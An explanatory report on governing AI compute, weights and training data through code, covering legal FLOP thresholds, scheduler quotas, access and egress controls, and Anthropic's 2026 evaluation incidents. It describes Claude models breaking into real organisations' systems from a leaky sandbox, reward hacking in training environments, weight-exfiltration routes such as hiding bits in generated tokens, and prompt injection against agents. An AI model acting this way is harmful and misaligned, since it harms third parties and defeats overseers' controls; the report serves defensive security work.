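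Even specialists disagree about whether this amounts to a quota. Palancher introduced an add-on in *Announcing slurm-quota* (January 2026), arguing that Slurm has no built-in way to enforce limits on GPU time. Bjørn-Helge Mevik of the University of Oslo replied that Slurm's GrpTRESMins setting does this. Palancher answered that a limit on an account loosens over time unless administrators completely disable the fading of recorded usage. Both are right, since the feature exists but needs settings that many clusters lack. The add-on checks a job at submission, but Slurm does not repeat that check when it requeues the job after a node fails. This matters for large training runs, which restart often.

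Other settings can also weaken the limit without removing it. Slurm enforces limits only if administrators turn enforcement on, SchedMD explains. Jobs under a QOS with a usage factor of 0 add nothing to the total, however many GPUs they hold. If the limit names one type of GPU, a user can avoid it by requesting a GPU without naming a type, unless administrators install a script that rejects such requests. The older manual text in SchedMD's *Bank Account Allocations, and Node-Based Accounting* says that Slurm does not enforce the limit if it is set on the cluster's top-level account, so setting it there would not cap the whole cluster. An auditor would therefore need the full configuration as well as the line that sets the limit.

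On Kubernetes, administrators have to build a running total of compute use themselves. A simpler approach is to limit how long each job may run. The GPU service of EIDF, a data facility in Edinburgh, rejects jobs without a queue label and ends every job after 35 days by default. A job using 1,024 GPUs for 35 days would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But training programs save checkpoints, so a researcher can get past the limit by submitting a new job that continues from the last checkpoint.

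A better approach extends the company's register of training runs. Suppose the register lists the GPU-seconds that each run has left. One more condition in the admission policy could then read:

```
- expression: "object.spec.parallelism * 8 *
    object.spec.activeDeadlineSeconds <=
    int(params.data[object.metadata.labels['run-number']])"
  message: "run has too few GPU-seconds left"
```

The expression multiplies the number of pods by eight GPUs and by the job's time limit. If run-0417 has an allowance of 720,000 GPU-hours, a job with a 28.5-day limit passes and one with a 30-day limit does not. A job without a time limit causes an error, which the policy treats as a refusal. The policy can only read the register, so another program has to subtract what each job uses, and two jobs that arrive before it does so could both pass. The method also relies on the researcher typing the correct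 run number.

### What the laws count

Four laws use a threshold for training compute:

| Law | Threshold | Applies from | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, through its enforcement decree | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further conditions | January 2026 | Identify and manage risks over the system's life |
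| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | January 2026 | Publish information about the model, report critical incidents; more for large companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | January 2027 | Similar to California's |

None of them forbids a developer to cross the threshold. They attach duties to models above it, so a cap in code that stopped a run at 10²⁵ FLOP would go further than the law requires. A warning is more useful, because the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. For example, a running total could alert the company's lawyers at 80% of the threshold. With 1,024 H100s, they would then have 57 days before the model reached it. With 100,000 H100s, the whole run to 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 70 hours, so they would have about 14 hours.

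An earlier US rule, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, also set a threshold based on a data centre's peak computing capacity. It required reports on clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), which is the peak rate of about 101,000 H100s. An administrator can check whether a cluster exceeds such a threshold from the inventory, without knowing what anyone runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

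For the thresholds still in force, a company has to decide which work counts towards a model's total compute. A recital of the AI Act includes activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.) Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

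| Work | EU AI Act | California | What the scheduler needs to be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Which model the job trains |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Which model it started from, and that model's total so far |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts if before release | Counts | That the GPUs generating answers belong to the training run |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | SB 53 does not name it | Which model will learn from the text |
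| Answering users | Does not count | Does not count | That nobody will train on the answers |

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates based on the number of GPUs, their running time, peak rate and utilization, which is the formula above. They allow an error of 30%. If a company assumed 40% utilization when it was really 52%, its estimate would be 23% too low. That is within the allowed error for a report, but a cap that relied on the estimate would let the model's actual compute pass the threshold well before the estimated total reached the limit.

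Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None had set up an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

### Where the scheduler needs a label

The scheduler can count a job's GPU-hours but cannot identify what the job calculated. Pretraining is the easiest stage to recognise, because thousands of GPUs work on one job for weeks, but even then the scheduler cannot identify which earlier model the job started from. Ten runs like `pretrain-0417`, each continuing from the last one's checkpoint, add up to almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, and an eleventh would take the model past the threshold. If each run has its own number in the register, no entry would show more than a tenth of that total. The company would need a register of models in which each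 new version's total includes its parent's.

Reinforcement learning is harder to cap with rules in code. In this method, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Some GPUs generate the attempts while others adjust the weights. The first group runs the same kind of software as a server that answers customers, often on the same shared pool of GPUs, as in CNCF's *Building an AI factory on Kubernetes* (2026). A server could answer customers during the day and generate training text at night without any change to its job file. Software can guess the type of work from power use and network traffic, but a developer could try to disguise the pattern.

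Labels do not settle how to count the compute behind distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's answers. Under the AI Act, the compute that produced the answers would count as synthetic data generation, but the Act does not clearly count the compute that trained the larger model. The small model could therefore gain much of the larger one's ability while its total stays far below the threshold. When another company modifies a model, the guidelines generally treat that company as a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute, so it may have to estimate a number that the original developer keeps secret.

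A company doesn't need labels if everything it ran on all its machines adds up to less than 10²⁵ FLOP, because none of the models it trained from scratch can have passed that figure. A company with 256 H100s could make this argument for over a year using only its bills, even if it assumed full utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. A company with a cluster of 800,000 GPUs, the largest that AWS supports, could not, because if they were H100s they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than nine hours at 40% utilization. Company-wide totals are therefore enough to clear small developers, but the companies that the laws were written for have to say which GPU-hours belong to which model.

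### Does training compute still measure the right thing?

Even a perfect count of training compute would be of little use if it no longer indicated what a model could do. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this was beginning to happen. Thresholds are based on the assumption that developers make models more capable mainly by pretraining them on more data with more compute. But the supply of good text is limited. Caputo cited an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens worldwide, against roughly 15 trillion used for a leading model, and reports that the largest companies were disappointed with their latest pretraining runs. Meanwhile, "reasoning" models were improving by doing more computation while they answered a question, and this inference does not count towards a training total.

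Caputo expected that a model below the threshold might match one above it if it had more time to reason. He also expected that more companies might reach the frontier, so regulators could no longer rely on watching a few well-known ones. He thought the AI Act's wording, which refers to the compute used for training, would need to be "stretched quite far" to cover reasoning models.

Models learn to reason well mostly through reinforcement learning, and the AI Act's recital and SB 53 both count the compute used for it before release. A company that shifts compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore still has that compute counted, although the total then depends more on how the compute is labeled. Only the compute used to answer users' questions is excluded. If it were included, a small, harmless model could pass 10²⁵ FLOP just because many people used it.

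A cap on how many GPUs a developer holds at once suits inference better than training. If one copy of a model needs eight GPUs, a quota of 1,024 allows at most 128 copies at a time, however long they run. An ordinary ResourceQuota, or a Kueue queue with no borrowing, could enforce a limit on how many agents a company runs at once. No current legal threshold works this way.

Defenders of thresholds can also say that a threshold need not measure danger precisely, because it is meant to pick out models for closer examination. Ansari explains that supporters of compute governance value compute because regulators can detect it, restrict access to it and quantify it, which is much harder with algorithms or data. The AI Act also does not depend on the threshold alone, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The evidence for the end of pretraining was also weak from the start.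 Caputo acknowledged that other observers disputed the reports, and he made his case conditionally.

The reply is fairly convincing for a threshold that triggers an examination, but less so for a cap meant to keep capabilities below some level. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so the same cap permits a more capable model each year. Ansari also reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, or tenfold in 20 months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that it continues to single out the largest models. Growth in compute is therefore a reason to raise the number, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. A company can change the number in its admission policy in a minute, but the Commission would have to decide which reason matters more before changing the legal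 threshold.

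## Can rules in code limit who reaches model weights and training data?

A cap on compute limits what a developer can train but does not protect the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer's rules don't apply. Training data is different because a developer often holds it legally but may use it only on certain conditions, such as for evaluation but not training. A company can write rules about both in code, but they work better for weights, which are a few very large files that the company itself wants to protect, than for data, which is easy to copy, mix and rename.

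### Roles and attributes

Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions, such as "may start jobs in the language-models namespace", to a role and assigns people to it. Most Kubernetes clusters authorize requests this way. Roles are easy to audit because the list of people in a role shows who can use its permissions. But the number of roles can grow quickly. A company with 30 teams, four models and three actions (running a model, fine-tuning it and copying it) would need 360 roles to control every combination separately.

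Attribute-based access control decides each request by checking current facts about the person, the object and the circumstances. One rule can then cover all 30 teams by letting people read the weights of any model their team owns. But whoever edits the facts controls access, so a personnel clerk who moves somebody to another team also lets that person read the new team's model weights. To find out who can read a model's weights, an auditor has to evaluate the rule for every employee, and the result may change when the facts do.

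Companies usually combine the two. This rule is in Cedar, the access language described earlier:

```
permit (principal in Group::"researchers",
        action == Action::"readWeights", resource)
when { principal.team == resource.team &&
       context.approver in Group::"weight-approvers" &&
       context.approver != principal &&
       context.now < context.approvalExpires };
```

The first line checks a role, and the conditions check attributes. The researcher's team must own the model, someone else on a list of approvers must have agreed, and the approval must still be valid. If the request names no approver, Cedar skips the rule and refuses the request. But the application that calls Cedar supplies the approver's name and the time, so an attacker who controls the application can fake both.

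### RAND's five levels

How strict such rules should be depends on who might try to steal the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and sorted protections into five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of its rules on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups can open the weights; a log records who did |
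| SL2 | Professionals who pick easy targets | Weights stay on servers; staff log in with hardware keys |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | Nobody has permanent access; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except in production |

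Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL3, RAND explicitly lists policy-as-code, in which code enforces security policies so that they don't depend on staff to comply. RAND also calls for frequently comparing the software that protects the weights with a secured reference copy, which is a form of drift detection.

The levels are based on expert judgement, not test results. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

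### How people and programs open the weights

An account with standing access can open the weights at any time. If 50 researchers have such accounts, a stolen password could work during any of 438,000 account-hours a year. If each researcher instead requests access once a week and it expires after four hours, the total falls by about 98%, to 10,400 hours. An attacker who has taken over an account can still wait for its next period of access or request one, so companies also require a second person to approve access.

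Anthropic described a system of this kind in a May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. An employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets another person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker needs to take over two accounts or persuade one approver. Persuading an approver may be easier if that person sees 40 requests a day and has never had a reason to refuse one. RAND warns about bypasses, such as a command that forces a change through or direct access to the files the approval tool is meant to guard.

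Two-person approval cannot cover programs, because they open the weights far more often than people do. A serving system, for example, loads the weights every time it starts another copy of the model. The company therefore approves the program itself, and the servers run only software with a valid signature. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for meeting RAND's highest security level, applies this to what it calls weight enclaves, the isolated systems that can read the weights. Every program there must be tested and signed before it runs, and researchers cannot write and run code interactively. Many researchers would find that hard to accept, since they usually investigate models interactively.

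A signed program can still be unsafe. RAND gives the example of a harmless-looking function that returns a single weight by its position, which a loop can call until it has returned them all. RAND therefore recommends that even authorized staff reach the weights only through interfaces that are hard to abuse in this way. For ordinary use, such an interface accepts text and returns text. Thiergart and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an attacker combines several approved operations that are each harmless alone, and report that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

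Engineers still have to reach the servers if the approval system fails during an outage, so many companies keep an emergency account that skips approval. The log protects against misuse of this account, so it should go to storage that the emergency user cannot change. Using the account should also alert several people at once, and the access should expire within an hour or so. RAND's highest security level leaves less room for exceptions. It rules out any alternative way to recover encryption keys, so a company that loses the keys can no longer read its data.

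### An identity for the agent

Suppose M. Kowalski asks an AI agent to summarise the results of `tool-use-test-14`. Kowalski's account can read the results, start jobs and, with approval, open weights. An agent running under this account can do the same, although its task needs only the results. The results may also contain instructions for the agent to do something else, planted by an outsider or the tested model. The log would show only Kowalski's name, so an investigator could not tell the person's actions from the agent's. To stop the agent, the security staff would have to lock Kowalski out too.

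It is better to give each agent an identity of its own. The platform that starts the agent issues a credential that lasts for the task and names both the agent and the person who started it. A policy engine can then allow an action only if it falls within all three sets of permissions:

P = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

The formula includes the user's set of permissions so that Kowalski cannot get around a restriction by sending an agent. The agent's set keeps it away from weights no matter who starts it, and the task's set removes any access the job does not need.

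Giving agents their own identities creates a loophole in two-person approval, because Kowalski could approve a request from Kowalski's own agent. The Cedar rule above would allow this, since the two identities differ. The rule needs another condition, `context.approver != principal.owner`, and the list of approvers should contain no agents. Code review records should also show whether a person or a model did the reviewing, since Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude helped to review routine code changes.

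Giving an agent an identity with narrow permissions does not help if the agent finds a password in a file and uses it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to steal its own weights as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for such a model. They place experiments run by AI models in confined environments with few privileges, outside the weight enclaves.

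### Limiting what leaves

Access rules fail when an attacker takes over an account or a program that they trust. Egress control then limits where the stolen data can go and how fast. A simple form is a Kubernetes network policy that denies all outbound traffic:

```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-outbound-traffic
  namespace: language-models
spec:
  podSelector: {}
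  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
```

A Kubernetes egress policy with an empty pod selector and no permitted destinations stops every pod in the namespace from opening connections, even to one another. Engineers then add policies for approved destinations, such as the other pods of the same job and the storage that holds the data. Since these files are in version control, a reviewer can see each new destination before it takes effect. Kubernetes allows a connection if any one policy permits it, so a careless policy that permits all addresses would undo the default, but an admission rule can reject such a policy. The cluster's network software must also support these policies, or they have no effect.

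Data can also leak through approved destinations. If a rule permits traffic to a cloud provider's storage service, an attacker may be able to send the weights to their own account on that service, unless another rule restricts which accounts can be used. DNS lookups, which turn names into network addresses, can also carry small amounts of data out.

A rate limit works whatever the destination. The time to send S bytes over a link of r bits per second is

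t = 8S / r.

Transferring one terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s and about 9 days at 10 Mbit/s. RAND gives a much lower example rate, 400 kilobytes an hour, for a server on which researchers may run any code.

| What the thief takes | Size | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete weights | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 285 years |
| The same weights, cut from 16 bits each to 4 | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 71 years |
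| A tenth of the original size | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 29 years |

RAND recommends planning for the last row or something smaller, because 4-bit copies still perform decently and a thief might need only part of a model. The limit should give security staff enough time to notice the theft and stop it. If that takes three days, the limit for 100 GB is about 3 Mbit/s for the combined traffic through all exits from the environment.

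One of RAND's examples shows how easily quotas for individual researchers can loosen a limit on total output. RAND suggests capping total output at less than 1% of the weights' size per year, or 10 GB for a terabyte of weights. It also suggests that approved researchers could each have a quota of 1 GB a month, for at most 50 accounts. Together, these accounts could take out 600 GB a year. A single dishonest researcher would get little, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 100 GB in two months.

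Rate limits on outgoing data suit research clusters best, because a serving system has to send answers to customers. At a million tokens a second and about four bytes a token, the text alone amounts to 32 Mbit/s. A limit that allows this much traffic would also let a thief copy out a terabyte in about three days. That would displace all the customer traffic, which somebody would notice, but at 1% of the traffic the theft would take about 290 days and be much harder to spot.

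The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Each view is plausible for some systems. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes to reduce the conflict between security and legitimate use by compressing answers, which shrink much more than weights do. The most capable model would pass only a few bits to a weaker one outside the protected environment, and the weaker model would write the full text.

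Another approach is to verify that a server's answers really came from the model, since a thief could hide stolen data in the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes this check. It also recommends checking the identity of people who send requests and letting the server send messages only in reply to a request, so that a thief inside needs an accomplice outside. According to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), verifying answers limits how much data can leak but cannot prevent all leaks. Some attacks that hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected over 250 responses. At 0.03 bits a token, a service generating a million tokens a second would need more than eight years to leak a terabyte, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens.

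All of this depends on weights being large. Thiergart and colleagues state that their hardware cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. The cap also obstructs the company's own work. Under their draft, anyone who wants to move a model to another site faster than the cap allows has to carry it there on encrypted storage, which could make training across several sites infeasible. The cap also doesn't protect the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which adapts the five levels to such knowledge, notes that a brief conversation can convey some of it.

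A customer can also learn about a model by querying it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites research in which an attacker recovered approximate weights or details of a model's design through its public interface. An attacker could also train a copy on the model's answers. Outbound rules allow this traffic by design, so the company has to limit what each customer can ask for.

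### What developers say they do

Anthropic has published the most detailed first-hand account of such measures among the sources discussed here. In its 2025 report, it describes its outbound limits as preliminary and experimental. It says the limits had already forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, and that they should eventually be low enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult. It does not say how low they were. Anthropic also describes signed code changes and a list of permitted programs for employees' devices, which is separate from the signed-software rule for servers that hold weights.

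Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, that fewer human and automated accounts have standing access to systems with weights or customer data, and that internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Anthropic says it did most of this work before the incidents of July 2026, in which its models reached the internet from an outside tester's misconfigured environment.

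Outsiders have checked only part of this. Anthropic reports that third parties audited its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, but does not say what they were. It also holds certifications such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which involve audits of a company's general security. It mentions no outside test of the default block on outbound traffic. It plans a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the incidents but not of the clusters' access rules.

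Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. It is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Two-person approval and expiring permissions match what RAND recommends at SL3, while outbound limits partly resemble SL4, where RAND wants hardware to enforce them. This evidence is not enough to place Anthropic on RAND's scale, because a level requires all its measures and Anthropic lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks.

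Security practices probably vary a lot across the wider industry. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, which would fail RAND's SL2. The SL5 draft's acknowledgements list Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, so staff of both companies contributed to the work on stricter rules, but the draft says that a listing does not imply endorsement.

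### Labels for data

For weights, the main question is who may read them. For data, it is also what they may do with it afterwards. A company can attach the conditions to each dataset as labels:

```
dataset: clinical-notes-7
permitted purposes: evaluation
location: EU
delete by: 31 December 2027
derived from: hospital-export-12
```

InfoQ's *Governing AI in the Cloud* recommends classifying data when it is created and enforcing the classification through access management and policy-as-code. This is sensible because the person who obtains a dataset is more likely to know its terms than a colleague who finds the files two years later. Software enforces the labels at different times.

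| Label | When software can enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | When a job asks to start | The job's owner states a false purpose |
| Location | When somebody creates storage or starts a job in a region | A job elsewhere reads the data over the network |
| Retention | On the deletion date | Copies and backups remain |
| Lineage | When a job writes a new dataset | Somebody makes the new dataset outside the pipeline |

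The following rule, in the Rego language, stops a training job from using data that the company may use only for evaluation. It assumes that every job file lists its datasets and purpose, and that a register holds the datasets' labels.

```
deny contains msg if {
  purpose := object.get(input.job, "purpose", "unstated")
  some name in input.job.datasets
  allowed := object.get(data.register, [name, "purposes"], [])
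  not purpose in allowed
  msg := sprintf("%s: not licensed for %s", [name, purpose])
}
```

If `pretrain-0417` lists `clinical-notes-7` and gives `training` as its purpose, the engine returns "clinical-notes-7: not licensed for training" and the job does not start. An evaluation job with the same dataset passes. The two `object.get` calls supply default values for missing fields, so the rule also rejects a job with no stated purpose and any dataset that is not in the register.

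A researcher could still leave the dataset off the job's list. The company can close this gap by giving each job a storage credential that opens only the datasets it listed. The researcher could also label a training job as an evaluation. The company can make that less useful by blocking evaluation jobs from writing to the storage where it keeps model checkpoints. The training could still run, but the result would be hard to keep.

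### ODRL and the blueprint for decentralized AI

Rules like this one use a company's own vocabulary, so a hospital and a developer would each have to translate the other's terms. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium since 2018, gives them a common form. An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each refers to an asset and an action, and can carry constraints. In simplified form:

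```
permission:
  target: clinical-notes-7
  action: use
  constraint: purpose equals evaluation
prohibition:
  target: clinical-notes-7
  action: distribute
```

ODRL states the terms of use but does not enforce them. A program has to check each request against the terms, and both parties must agree on what counts as "evaluation", for example whether it includes choosing between two versions of a model that is still in training. Croissant, a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets, supports ODRL, so a dataset's description can include the terms.

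*A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing enforcement. Its contributors, from organisations including MLCommons, Google, Intel and Nvidia, address cases in which the data, the model and the computers belong to parties who do not yet trust one another. In their main example, a hospital offers a dataset to researchers who have signatures from designated people and have paid a fee. A researcher submits the signatures and the receipt to a policy engine, which checks that both are genuine and name the same person. The engine then issues a "capability package", a signed approval for one operation by one user. The researcher presents this package to a guardian, the program that holds the dataset. The guardian checks only that the right policy issued the package, then lets the researcher download the data.

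This division lets the hospital change its terms without reconfiguring the guardian. But because the guardian doesn't have access to the terms, it can't detect when they become stricter, so a package issued last month may still open the data unless it expires or the hospital can revoke it. Kassem and colleagues don't discuss this problem, and they present a design with worked examples, not results from a running system.

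Once the researcher has downloaded the data, the hospital depends on her to respect the terms. Kassem and colleagues therefore describe a stricter version, in which the hospital requires a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders what it is. The package then lists this hardware as the recipient instead of the researcher, so the guardian sends the data only there. In another example, the data never leaves the hospital, and researchers send a training program there and receive only updates to the model. The hospital allows only algorithms it has approved and requires at least one other data provider to take part. Software checks these conditions, but a trusted third party still has to judge whether the research proposal is acceptable.

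### What labels cannot do

A policy engine checks a dataset's label, not its content. If someone copies the clinical notes into a folder called `web-text-3` and labels it for training, the rule above will let `pretrain-0417` read them.

One response is to scan the content. Comparing hashes takes little compute but finds only exact copies, so changing a single character defeats it. Tools that look for near-duplicates catch lightly edited text, and classifiers can recognise likely medical records or names. Both miss some cases, and a scanner that found 99% of a million patient records would leave 10,000 in the dataset. Scanning is also of little use for licences, because nothing in a text shows whether its owner permitted training on it. Only a comparison with a list of known restricted works can suggest that. Thiergart and colleagues call for scanning to detect text planted to corrupt a model,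 but concede that the best available methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

Labels also get lost without any bad intent. A training pipeline removes duplicates, splits documents, converts them into tokens and mixes the result with hundreds of other sources. Lineage tracking is meant to carry the labels along. When a job writes a new dataset D from sources D₁ to Dₙ, the storage system can assign it the strictest combination of their terms:

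purposes(D) = purposes(D₁) ∩ … ∩ purposes(Dₙ)

deletion date(D) = the earliest of their deletion dates

Having datasets inherit the usage labels of their sources works well as long as every step runs in the pipeline and the storage system applies the rule, so that engineers cannot forget it. It fails when somebody downloads a sample to a laptop and later uploads it as a new dataset. It can also be too strict. If one evaluation-only file enters a collection of ten million training documents, the whole collection becomes unusable for training. If another source permits only training, the intersection of the permissions is empty and nobody may use the mixture for anything. Someone then needs authority to relax the label after removing the file, and a company could require two people to approve that change.

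Secure enclaves, which include trusted execution environments, reduce the need to trust whoever handles the data. The data owner encrypts the dataset and releases the key only to hardware that proves it is running an approved program, so the developer's own administrators should not be able to copy the plain text. This is the strongest of these protections against copying, as long as the approved program offers no other way to get the data out. Kassem and colleagues mention checking that the program accepts no remote logins or incoming connections. The hardware also has weaknesses. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the accompanying processor, and that the makers of commercial systems do not claim that their products resist physical attacks.

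An enclave used for training also has to release the trained model. Models memorise some of their training text, and an outsider can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. Kassem and colleagues suggest simulating such attacks before release, or requiring differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, which developers of leading models would be reluctant to accept.

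Access rules cannot remove what a model has already learned from its training data. Suppose the company trained a model on `clinical-notes-7` in 2026 by mistake. On 31 December 2027 the storage system deletes the files as the label requires, but the model still contains whatever it learned from them. Retraining without the data removes its influence but takes as much compute as the original run. Exact replay is an alternative only if the company prepared for it before training began. Methods that need less compute adjust the finished weights to suppress the unwanted knowledge, but they generally cannot guarantee its removal. The company can at least list the datasets used in each entry in its register of training runs. If a hospital withdraws its permission, the company then knows which models learned from the hospital's data and can decide whether to retrain them or stop using them.

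## What goes wrong when the definitions or the rules are mistaken?

Software applies a mistaken definition as reliably as a correct one, and the people who depend on the definition may have no reason to check it. Anthropic found such a mistake in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. In six runs, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents, one for each organisation. All three began in a test environment run by Irregular, which carries out evaluations for Anthropic. Both companies believed the environment had no internet connection.

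### A description that was wrong

The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs, the model could not reach its simulated target and found the website of a real company with the same name. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

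The prompt stated what Anthropic believed about the network, but nobody had checked that statement against the network itself. The model acted on the statement and mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The testers had little reason to watch closely, since an exercise with only fictional targets looks low-risk. Anyone reviewing the prompt beforehand would have found nothing wrong with it. Drift detection might also have missed the problem, because if Irregular's files declared a network with internet access, the desired and actual states matched, and the only mismatch was with a sentence in another company's prompt.

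Mistakes that leave an environment too open also tend to stay hidden because the tests still run, whereas closing it too tightly makes tests fail and somebody complains within hours. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

In a follow-up on 31 August, Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It said it had also needed explicit limits in the prompt, a process to verify that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could stop a run. The company partly blamed its models as well, because they may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and because they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than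 to a failure of the models.

Of the three models, the oldest continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped, but only after it had broken in. Three cases are too few to justify counting a model's own judgement as a layer of defence.

An accurate description of the environment would not prevent every incident of this kind. OpenAI disclosed the same month that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, the testers deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

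### Checking the seal before every run

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, the sandbox by default has no internet access and connects only to the model's API, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.

The check has to test the running network, because the files are what may be wrong. Before starting the model, an evaluator could run a script inside the sandbox that makes these attempts:

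```
look up example.com                 must fail
connect to example.com, port 443    must fail
connect to a public package site    must fail
connect to the model's API          must succeed
```

The last line is a control. If the script is broken, or the sandbox's network has not started yet, every connection fails. Without the control, the evaluator would take these failures as proof that the sandbox is sealed.

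A probe like this finds an open connection even if no model has tried to use it, in which case transcripts wouldn't show it. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after an evaluation. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance.

The probe tests only the routes its author thought of, so a forgotten proxy could stay open. Anthropic therefore recommends having the tested model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model should do this under close supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. Evaluators should also confirm that each exercise is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks elsewhere, as happened in two of the three incidents.

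Anthropic also changed its advice on prompts. If somebody misconfigures the network, the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies.

These practices depend on the partner, who runs the check in its own environment. A developer could also have its API refuse an evaluation's requests until the partner submitted fresh probe results, but a partner with a badly written probe would still submit a clean result.

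### Mistakes that a model learns

In reinforcement learning, each task has an environment, which includes the files and tools the model can use and the program that scores its attempts. If the scoring program has a mistake, training rewards the wrong behaviour. Correcting the program afterwards does not remove what the model has already learned.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them. In February it had undone three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up from environments that did mention one. Anthropic also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide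 its reasoning. It traced the accident to several misconfigurations in the software that ran the environments, and found other problems caused by accumulated messy code.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments for roughly a month. One group rebuilt the software while the owners of the environments tested and repaired them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included broken tasks, misconfiguration and reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task). It reinstated them only after repair, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run. Environments and rewards must now conform to an agreed specification.

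The specification will probably last longer than certification. If every environment declares in the same place which text the model trains on, one check can cover all of them. Certification is weaker because it depends on people with limited time. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

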